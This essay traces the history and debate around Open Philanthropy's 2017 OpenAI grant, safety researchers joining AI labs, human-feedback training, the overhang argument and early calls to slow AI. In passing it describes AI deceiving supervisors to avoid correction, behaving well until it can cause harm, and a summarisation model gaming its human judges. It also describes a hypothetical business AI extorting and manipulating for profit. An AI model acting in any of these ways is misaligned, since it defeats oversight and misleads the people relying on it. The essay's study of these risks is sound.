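OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, high-quality basic research and analysis of future policy problems.

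Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to an organisation in industry that was trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the field, and employed top researchers. Few organisations met this description, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected such organisations to make safety research respectable, provide jobs for people who wanted to do it, and influence policy once powerful AI looked close.

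Open Philanthropy also tried to explain why the grant was so much larger than its other grants in the field. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Because Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, it preferred a relationship that would let it react to events over a bet on one line of research.

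Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but that alone does not make the grant a good one, because OpenAI's importance also increased the harm of speeding it up or making it more trusted than it deserved to be. Open Philanthropy did not discuss on the grant page whether its money might speed up AI or intensify competition. It considered general support for OpenAI "likely beneficial on its own", apart from the board seat. It mentioned that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on openness, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources, so it knew the argument about careless rivals.

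Open Philanthropy's page on the grant now includes a statement that the grant was not an investment and that Open Philanthropy holds no equity in OpenAI. An April 2024 copy of the page lacks that statement, which appears to have been added after critics began asking about the grant again.

The disclosure that people quote most often comes at the end. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also explained that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it did not say whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano.

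The mathematician Sarah Constantin addressed this in an April 2017 comment on Hoffman's essay. "From the outside, this looks like nepotism," she wrote. She accepted that people often hear about good projects through friends, but thought they should then judge those projects by impersonal standards, just as someone might get a friend a job interview without handing them the job. She saw no survey of the alternatives on the grant page, and no mention of Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab or Baidu.

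Constantin also argued more generally that a funder can publish its evidence when it backs the most effective organisation, but when it backs an organisation in order to improve it, it does its good work in private. Outsiders then have to take the results on trust. This problem has affected much of the later argument about the grant.

### What MIRI got

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was an eighth of what OpenAI got over the same number of years, but a larger share of the recipient's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the funder now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which suggests a budget of roughly $2.5 million a year. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent around $32 million in total. Open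 Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered a little under a third of that.

Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. It raised the sum after an outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It had also funded several other groups by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement. It remained sceptical overall, but thought MIRI's approach had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable because it was so different from everybody else's.

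Open Philanthropy asked an outside expert for an opinion of MIRI's technical work before increasing its support for MIRI. Its grant to OpenAI was eight times as large, but it justified that grant mostly by the access the money would bring. Neither grant paid for work on slowing AI down.

### Hoffman's argument and the replies

Hoffman argued that the grant did harm whether or not OpenAI was on the path to superintelligence. If it was, DeepMind now had a credible competitor close behind and would be more tempted to hurry. With its earlier comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work without falling behind if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. OpenAI's habit of publishing would also help other groups catch up, including some that cared less about safety.

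Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was taking money, talent and attention from groups that worked on the real problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Karnofsky's time was also scarce, and much of the time he spent on AI safety would now go to OpenAI.

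Hoffman had once shared a house with Christiano and thought highly of him. But Hoffman was puzzled by how well-meaning people had ended up funding what he considered the thing most likely to make the problem worse. He said he had talked to many people in the community and found none who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

Christiano replied, speaking for himself, and agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment and that coordination gets harder as the number of groups grows. But he thought a well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to damage it. He asked whether Hoffman, if he had been in Musk's position and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to behave destructively, would really have left the field to them and hoped for the best.

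He also doubted that openness mattered much, because future competitors at the frontier would need hardware and skilled researchers far more than access to results from 2017. He thought an AI monopoly had always been very unlikely. If that is right, Hoffman's picture of an unhurried DeepMind was never realistic. Another commenter pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Hoffman answered that if OpenAI was just one lab among many, its main effect was to divert enthusiasm that belonged elsewhere.

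One reader, Andrew Schreiber, considered the idea of slowing down and rejected it. He thought DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, by beating the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go and humiliating professional players across Asia. He expected China to see any attempt to slow international progress as bad faith. He concluded that the race had already begun and that the best hope was to make progress on safety as quickly as possible. Hoffman had not asked for a slowdown, though his essay implies that things were better when DeepMind was well ahead.

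### Yudkowsky's six requirements

That November Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, explained to an AI researcher what a good project would need. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The document stayed unpublished until 2022. He had been complaining that there was "no good guy group in AGI", by which he meant that somebody who wanted to help humanity had no project worth joining. He listed six requirements:

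- **Trustworthy command.** Nobody with legal or practical control of the AI opposes aligning it or wants to give it away.
- **Research closure.** The project can keep its discoveries secret.
- **Strong operational security.** Foreign intelligence agencies cannot steal the code.
- **Commitment to the common good.** The leaders and staff can credibly promise to use the AI for everyone's benefit, now and in the distant future.
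- **Alignment mindset.** Everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard, and somebody with technical control can invent new safety measures when the old ones fail.
- **Resources.** The project has enough talent, computing power and secret knowledge to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

Yudkowsky thought a careful project needed both secrecy and a lead because he expected a period of at least a year in which it had an AGI but could not yet align it well enough to carry out a pivotal act and stop its rivals. During that period, anybody with the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and kill everyone. A leak would therefore be fatal, and so would a rival six months behind, because the rival would have its own AGI before the careful project could stop it.

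He thought DeepMind had the best chance of gathering enough resources, and blamed Musk for ruining Hassabis's attempt to build a decisive lead. Musk, he wrote, "started an openness fad and an arms race, and probably got us all killed". He also worried about Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said expected AI to be friendly automatically and might object to alignment because it kept AI "chained up". He thought OpenAI did better safety research than DeepMind, but that none of it would apply to a serious AGI. If he had a lot of money and wanted to get something good out of OpenAI, he would probably start a separate organisation with any of its researchers who could pass screening.

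This is close to a direct reply to Open Philanthropy, which hoped that a good board member could improve an existing project. Yudkowsky thought a project could rarely acquire the right mindset that way, because people without it cannot tell who has it. He saw essentially no route that did not involve trusting himself, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, or possibly Christiano. He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but outsiders could not check, so a funder would have had to take his word for it.

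Some later participants in the debate have called this document the first expression of MIRI's support for a pause. The best evidence for that reading is the document's bleakness, since if no project is fit to build AGI, perhaps nobody should be building it. Yudkowsky also imagined a more competent civilisation with a single global project that could spend ten or more extra years on alignment, and he plainly thought this would be better.

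But he told his reader not to attempt such a project, because he thought nobody could create one with trustworthy people in charge and that trying would only produce a more dangerous competitor. He did not ask any lab to stop training models or any government to make them stop. A project that met his requirements would secretly race harder than the existing ones, then prevent everybody else from finishing. This is the institute's old plan to build safe AI first, with stricter conditions for starting.

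His later comments are consistent with this. In November 2021 an anonymous questioner asked whether he was pessimistic mainly for technical reasons or because people would fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered, "Technical difficulties". He thought that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI within months or a couple of years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem. It does sound like one, but Yudkowsky was treating a worldwide halt as too unlikely to plan for.

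In late 2022, MIRI made a clearer statement in favour of stopping. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, a collection of Soares's opinions, includes the view that ideally "Earth should take a break" from work that might bring AGI closer until people understand alignment better. Soares did not think the world would do this, so he asked individual researchers and organisations to hold back on their own. The 2017 document contains no such request, and very few people could have read it before 2022. It is better evidence of how much MIRI distrusted the labs than of any wish for a pause.

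### What would have happened without the grant?

Criticism of the grant increased greatly after OpenAI became famous. In 2024 a writer on LessWrong argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety, that anyone should have expected this from a company that stood to make enormous profits, and that outsiders should re-examine every major decision in which Karnofsky and Christiano had played a part. The writer thought the grant had given Open Philanthropy little influence, made OpenAI look safer than it was, encouraged people worried about AI to work there, and might have sped up the arrival of dangerous AI.

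Others replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for influence and never meant to make OpenAI faster. That is a fair account of its motive, but the funding could still have had that effect. Another reply was that somebody would have pointed out the mistake at the time if it had been obvious, but Hoffman and Constantin had done so.

The main defence of the grant is that it hardly changed OpenAI's path. One defender had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company somewhat before 2019, or its other backers might have given more. OpenAI had already been running for over a year by the time of the grant, and he put the chance that it would never have started at effectively zero.

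A critic answered with a simple calculation in which each research bet costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an AI model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. Thirty million dollars pays for thirty bets, which give about a 26% chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI could afford three hundred bets without the grant, its chance would already be about 95%, and thirty more would add only about one percentage point. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. Its backers had pledged up to $1 billion but might not have paid all of it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

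It is also hard to say what the seat achieved. The same defender recalled that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but conceded that it is hard to show what a board would have done without a particular member. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year. In November 2023 she and three other members fired Altman. He returned within days, and she lost her seat. Some defenders think that buying the original seat was reasonable and that the real mistake was losing both seats.

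Others had pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years. If OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year, as the power used to train the largest models has, that fifth will be less than a thousandth of what it has in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024.

Karnofsky gave his view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023, before the fight over Altman. He agreed that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force, and thought a similar company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also said that judging the grant was different from judging OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take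 part in early decisions.

To show that the grant was good, its defenders need to argue that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that it would have behaved worse without Karnofsky on the board. These claims are in some tension, because if the money was so easy to replace, OpenAI had little reason to listen to the person who brought it. The defender who had reread the messages replied that young companies routinely give board seats to large backers, and that Altman had offered this one casually, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. But OpenAI's willingness to give Karnofsky a seat doesn't show that the seat gave him much influence.

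The critics' case depends on the grant having made OpenAI faster or more respectable than it would otherwise have been, by enough to outweigh whatever Karnofsky achieved. The argument about respectability may be stronger, because an endorsement from the field's largest funder was harder to replace than $10 million a year. Their case also depends on there having been a better use for the money. The LessWrong writer suggested that it could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade, or an annual Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety for three to five years. Neither Hoffman nor Constantin had proposed a public campaign of that kind in 2017.

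## How did working with the labs become normal?

Between 2016 and 2022, many people who feared advanced AI came to see a job at OpenAI or DeepMind as one of the best ways to make it safer. The case for such jobs began as a technical argument. Paul Christiano thought somebody might build human-level AI with methods that already existed. If so, researchers could start learning to control it immediately, and the labs were good places to do that. People who took these jobs found further arguments for working at the labs, and some of these were also arguments for building more powerful AI sooner.

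### AI without new ideas

In November 2016 Christiano considered the possibility that people would build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, by using ordinary machine learning with far more computing power. He called this "prosaic" AGI and gave it a better than 10% chance. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI came within fifteen years as if it came later. Because prosaic AGI was the kind most likely to come soon, he thought it should probably be the field's largest focus.

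He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that work. To show the danger, he imagined a program that runs a whole business and whose reward is profit. The shareholders and the courts can restrain the program while it is weak, but a much stronger one could lobby, extort and manipulate its way to higher profits. Nobody would know how to write a reward that captured what the shareholders really wanted.

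Christiano considered a form of restraint in which everyone would agree to use only weakened systems that people could control. But anyone who cheated would gain an economic advantage, and a few cheats with powerful AI might overtake the honest majority. He thought humanity would probably cope, but he found the chance of disaster unacceptable.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper theory of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He wanted to know if this one had none, because people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He suspected that AI researchers would not discuss such coordination seriously until they had strong evidence that alignment was infeasible. His plan allowed for a campaign to stop AI, but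 only after a serious attempt to make AI safe had failed.

### Training with human feedback

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and worked on teaching programs to do things that people can recognise but cannot define with a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict people's choices, and the first program trained on the rewards that the model predicted.

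The reward model gives each clip a score. If two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ), so a clip that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula, using about an hour of human judgement.

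Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to language, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. To stop the new model from drifting into nonsense that scored well, the researchers subtracted a penalty, *β* log(*π*/*ρ*), from each reward. *π* and *ρ* are the probabilities that the new model and the original give to the same text, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The new model therefore loses points for text that the original would almost never have written.

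Summaries turned out less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet people still preferred its summaries to ones humans had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model had learned to satisfy its judges without doing the job they wanted, a harmless example of something safety researchers feared.

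Christiano never thought human feedback would be enough. People cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, and a treacherous AI might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to correct. He wanted to move on to iterated amplification, in which people split a hard question into parts that AI helpers can answer. His colleague Geoffrey Irving preferred debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that AIs trained on feedback should help people judge the next, more capable ones. All three plans needed a way to train AIs on expensive human judgements, so they began with the same engineering.

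That engineering also improved the labs' products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3 and presented the result, InstructGPT, as progress in making models do what their users intend. Human judges preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, cautioned that the small model had probably learned those particular judges' preferences.

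Irving took the approach to DeepMind. Richard Ngo (2026) recalled in *What just happened?* that DeepMind had paid little attention to large language models before Irving arrived. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, now thinks safety arguments there often became excuses for building more powerful AI. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but that a real chatbot needed it.

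### Was this safety work?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success turned a technical disagreement into an argument about responsibility. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder problems until they had built a simple solution like RLHF and seen where it failed, and that without it they would waste time on problems it already solved.

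He thought it unwise to delay AI by declining to make it do what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would turn against them. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had made him one of the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He also guessed that this work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

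Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra research spending, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He did not believe that others would have developed the method as soon. He said the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that had built the necessary system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

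Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its ease of use, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He thought training on good examples of conversations would have worked about as well as the method OpenAI used. He expected that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have found that method or an equally good one without help from safety researchers. But he accepted that somebody could reasonably call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

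Both men's estimates rest on little more than judgement, and they differ by an enormous factor. But Habryka identified a real difficulty for the defence. He recalled people telling him that they worked on human feedback because it might not happen without them. If that was true, they deserve some of the blame for the products as well as credit for whatever safety the work brought, but they deserve less of both if others would have done it anyway.

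### Influence from within

Open Philanthropy had paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, but a researcher could hope to influence the company by working there. In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, a former MIRI employee suggested that many machine learning researchers care mainly about technical problems and pick up their opinions about AI's effects from the people they have lunch with. He suggested that safety-minded colleagues could change those opinions, or interest a clever researcher in a harmless problem instead of a dangerous one. He recommended that people who took safety seriously consider working at OpenAI.

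The WebGPT project shows how far such influence went. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from what it found. According to Ngo, Schulman argued that this counted as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety researchers joined him. A former team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

Habryka considered WebGPT one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had undertaken, because it rewarded a model for acting on the internet in ways that pleased people. Christiano answered in 2022 that people had discussed the danger informally and that he had found the case that it was dangerous weak. He thought the project would probably not have gone ahead if the case had been strong, but he feared that OpenAI would do other risky things despite good arguments against them.

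Christiano also wrote that many safety-minded employees at OpenAI had objected to decisions that sped AI up, and that this was a factor in many of the departures. He thought the company had made AI arrive sooner and had not adequately considered the downsides. So the employees could be heard on a particular project, at least when its leaders shared their concerns, but they had much less control over how fast the company moved.

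### Access to the best models

In 2020, a researcher outside the labs could read about GPT-3 but could not retrain it or watch it learn. Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. Such systems might show failures that people had only imagined, such as deceiving their supervisors to avoid correction.

This is a good reason to want access to a powerful model, but some of Christiano's colleagues took it as a reason to build one. Irving recalled that his team had struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". In 2019 Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. As Ngo understands it,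 Irving supported building bigger models for safety's sake, and Christiano opposed it inside the company.

Critics also doubted how much anyone could learn from these models. In a 2022 discussion, one alignment researcher argued that the worst failures go unnoticed in testing and appear only when an AI is powerful enough to exploit its freedom. If so, experiments on a weaker model would give false comfort. Another participant expected some visible signs of power-seeking before it was too late, but pointed out that researchers would still have to turn those signs into a solution. Neither view supports building ever stronger models without a plan for what to do when the signs appear.

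### The overhang argument

Some people at OpenAI used the overhang argument to claim that faster progress now could be safer, because it would leave less unused hardware, money and know-how to make later progress sudden. The point is easier to see with invented figures. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous once somebody spends $10 billion on training a single model, and that spending can follow either of two paths:

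| Year | Early and gradual | Late and sudden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 6 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| 8 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Dangerous AI arrives in year eight on both paths. On the gradual path, researchers have by then spent six years studying models of intermediate strength, and governments have had time to notice what is happening. On the sudden path, spending rises ten-thousandfold in two years, and everyone faces the dangerous model with experience of only weak ones. If those are the only two choices, the gradual path is clearly better.

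A related argument was that chips get cheaper over time, so a dangerous model would cost more if built early, and its makers would find it harder to afford one ten times larger soon afterwards. This is why Christiano preferred a world in which training transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion. In the 2020 discussion, another LessWrong user compared OpenAI's work on larger models to refining uranium in microgram quantities. He thought the worst outcome would be for researchers to solve all the hard problems first and leave the easy step of scaling up until last.

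The weakest part of the argument is the table's assumption that the sudden path catches up by year eight. Early successes attract investors and engineers, who speed up the next round. If this shortens each tenfold increase on the gradual path from two years to eighteen months, dangerous AI arrives in year six, after researchers have had four and a half years with intermediate models. If, in addition, nobody would have risked $10 billion until year twelve without those early successes, then the early work has left the world six fewer years to prepare.

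Ngo makes this objection more generally, arguing that things take time, so people who start earlier can do more later. He adds that Christiano himself expected AI to improve itself gradually and continuously, which implies that an early push will compound. The overhang argument holds only if progress later runs into a limit that early work does not ease. The supply of chips was the best candidate, but demand from AI companies pays for new chip factories and data centres, so it also increases the supply.

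Sam Altman's use of the argument damaged it further. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger from unused computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add to the computing power he had described as a danger.

Even Christiano did not think the argument justified going faster overall. In 2022 he judged that the overhang effect was real and probably outweighed the direct safety research that slower progress would have allowed five years earlier. But he thought other costs of faster progress were larger still, including less time for the safety community to grow. For human feedback in particular, he estimated that effects like the overhang would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of holding the method back.

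### A safer lab in the lead

Many people joined a lab because they expected somebody to build AGI and cared a lot about who did. OpenAI's leaders worried that a malicious group would build it first. Some outside supporters thought OpenAI, which from 2019 capped the profits its investors could make, would be less likely to misuse AGI than an ordinary company.

OpenAI tried to address the obvious danger of this attitude in its 2018 charter. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), OpenAI warned in the charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

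The promise addresses the problem that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled, because a leading project that trusted the promise could take more precautions without fear that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to success. It would also need to know how far the other project had got, which a secretive lab would not reveal. The promise is also narrower than the conditional pause that protesters demanded in 2026. Under that pause every lab would halt, whereas OpenAI promised to give up only its own attempt at AGI and help the other project finish.

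Two years after the charter, a large group of employees, including Dario Amodei, decided that OpenAI was not the right place to do this work. They left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said in interviews that the group held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI did: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. Members of the group also trusted one another and wanted to work together. Jaan Tallinn, the longtime donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first investment round, worth $124 million.

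Habryka, who was not there and warned that he might be wrong, understood that many safety-minded staff in engineering and other jobs had clashed with OpenAI's leaders, mostly over safety. Hilton, an OpenAI employee, pointed out that none of the seven people on its main alignment team at the time had gone to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible, since much of the group that left had been building large models. Amodei had led much of that work, so Anthropic had the skills to compete at the frontier from the start. Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's research on understanding what happens inside models, also went to Anthropic, and most of that research at OpenAI stopped.

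In its first paper, which Ngo quotes, Anthropic set out to train a language assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. It explained that researchers once had a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, because no capable general AI existed, but that large language models had removed this excuse. Anthropic had to build a capable assistant before it could study one, so even its alignment research required making AI more useful.

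Whether the plan was good depends heavily on the people in charge. One critic objected in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's leaders, whose character he could judge only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he argued, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. The company did show some restraint by not releasing its assistant, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But OpenAI's founders had wanted a safer alternative to Google's DeepMind, Anthropic's founders then wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI, and both companies added to the competition.

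### Criticism before ChatGPT

Looking back, Ngo found very few public discussions of whether the labs were doing harm. He named Scott Alexander's 2015 essay, Hoffman's criticism two years later, a post by Adam Shimi, and Hilton's defence of OpenAI.

In 2020, Shimi, an alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI was increasing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Friends had asked him about GPT-3 and OpenAI's heavy investment in more capable models. He suggested comparing the real world with one in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers still did. He listed arguments on both sides and did not say that OpenAI should stop.

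Some readers objected to the question itself. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that it read to him as "Is everyone at OpenAI a moral monster?" He proposed asking whether OpenAI's efforts were counterproductive. Others defended the original wording, saying people should be able to ask whether an organisation was causing harm without accusing it of evil. Shimi changed the title to ask whether OpenAI's work would *unintentionally* increase the risk. One reader then complained that the new title ruled out the important possibility that OpenAI's leaders knowingly accepted some extra danger because they expected larger benefits.

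The answers were mixed. One LessWrong regular thought OpenAI was trying to reach AGI as fast as possible and was probably bringing it closer. But he was impressed by its caution in releasing models and its cap on profits, and grateful for its support of researchers such as Christiano. The former MIRI employee thought OpenAI had improved by becoming less open.

Jacob Hilton's post appeared in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft, though Hilton wrote that the views were his own. He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers making AI more capable, 30 working on alignment and 15 on policy. He said the company's leaders cared about the danger of extinction and that their disagreements with the alignment community were largely about facts. The leaders expected a slower takeoff, were more hopeful about solving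 alignment by experiment, and worried more about bad actors.

The post was more critical of OpenAI than its title suggests. Hilton thought GPT-3's release had created a somewhat competitive spirit around language models, and that OpenAI should put more effort into alignment. He was very unsure, but guessed that if he had to choose, he would slow down its work on capabilities rather than speed it up, all else being equal.

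Readers of the post were harsher. Habryka estimated that a typical OpenAI researcher was bringing dangerous AI closer about ten times as efficiently as one at DeepMind. Another reader compared the post to a tobacco company's promises of a smoke-free future.

Hilton has since changed his mind about much of the post. In December 2023 he regretted raising the departures to Anthropic, because he had not been able to do the subject justice. In March 2026 he added that many of his claims were no longer true and that he no longer held many of the opinions. He warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders "have a strong tendency to make misleading statements". These changes weaken his reassurance about the leaders' motives, which was the hardest part for outsiders to check. They do not prove that his figures were wrong in 2022, and he still roughly stood by an assessment of the post's accuracy that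 he had written in May 2024.

### Did ties to the labs keep people quiet?

The most direct evidence comes from Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. When he returned to Shimi's post in 2026, he found that he had given it a strong downvote. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He is relying on memory for the motive, but it is an embarrassing one and he had little reason to invent it.

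In 2020, the former MIRI employee who answered Shimi observed that the people who knew most about OpenAI were also closest to it, and so were likely to be careful about what they said. He wrote that it was easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were reducing the danger but very difficult to name three who were increasing it. Ngo searched for criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had made while working there and found none. Christiano published his doubts about the company's speed only after he left.

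OpenAI also had a legal way to discourage criticism. Its exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported this in May 2024, OpenAI announced in a statement, which Hilton quoted on LessWrong, that it was removing the clauses. The clauses may explain why some former employees said so little, but they cannot explain why people who had never worked there were silent too.

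Social pressure could influence those people. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, Agrippa complained that working to make AI more capable seemed like the worst thing a person could do by the movement's own standards, yet its members treated such jobs as normal. Many members had friends in those jobs or hoped to be hired for one themselves. People who stayed away from the labs got little credit for it. A researcher at a small group called ACS told Ngo that in early 2023 his colleagues had seen several ways to make language models more capable and had kept quiet about them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and he suspected that publishing would have made its members richer and better known.

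All of this is good evidence that ties to the labs softened criticism of them, but weaker evidence that the ties prevented calls for a slowdown, because people without such ties also rejected the idea. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion held after the release of GPT-3, one participant who placed himself on the margins of the field had never considered slowing the overall race "a tactic worth thinking about". He thought the race was already out of control and that nobody knew who all the competitors were. In 2021 Yudkowsky, who had no wish to please OpenAI, was nearly as dismissive of a worldwide halt. Conversely, Hilton still worked at OpenAI when he published his tentative preference for slowing down, in a post that its chief executive had read in draft.

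## Who first argued openly for slowing AI down, and what were the arguments?

People began arguing openly for slowing AI down between November 2021 and December 2022, mostly on LessWrong. They included a pseudonymous user called lc, three writers who wanted alignment researchers to spend more of their effort buying time, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, who were far better known, discussed the idea during the same period and gave reasons against it.

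### Yudkowsky's questioners

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from invited guests who were anonymous even to him. MIRI published an edited transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). In it, Yudkowsky told one guest that the obstacles were technical, and the guest objected that the real problem was humanity's failure to coordinate.

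Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a world with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a civilisation that shut down its computer industry and made powerful machines only in one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. He took the amount of cooperation he considered realistic as fixed and asked what would still kill everyone, a method that treats almost any problem politics might solve as technical.

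The guests repeatedly raised the idea of delay. One asked whether it was hopeless to spread enough public fear of this kind of research to make every project difficult. Yudkowsky asked what three months or two years of delay would be for, "if we all die at the end". He worried that fear would also block a project that had found a way to make AI safe, or would push the work into government, which he thought much harder to improve than DeepMind. The guest answered that lack of public support had probably slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought that case counted against spreading fear, because the public had rejected good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries. He expected officials to treat fear of AI as a reason to build it first.

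He did want one kind of slowdown. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up whenever they publish, which they do because it brings them status and higher pay. He wished DeepMind would let its staff keep discoveries secret and still earn promotions. That would have slowed the field with a lab's consent and without a public campaign.

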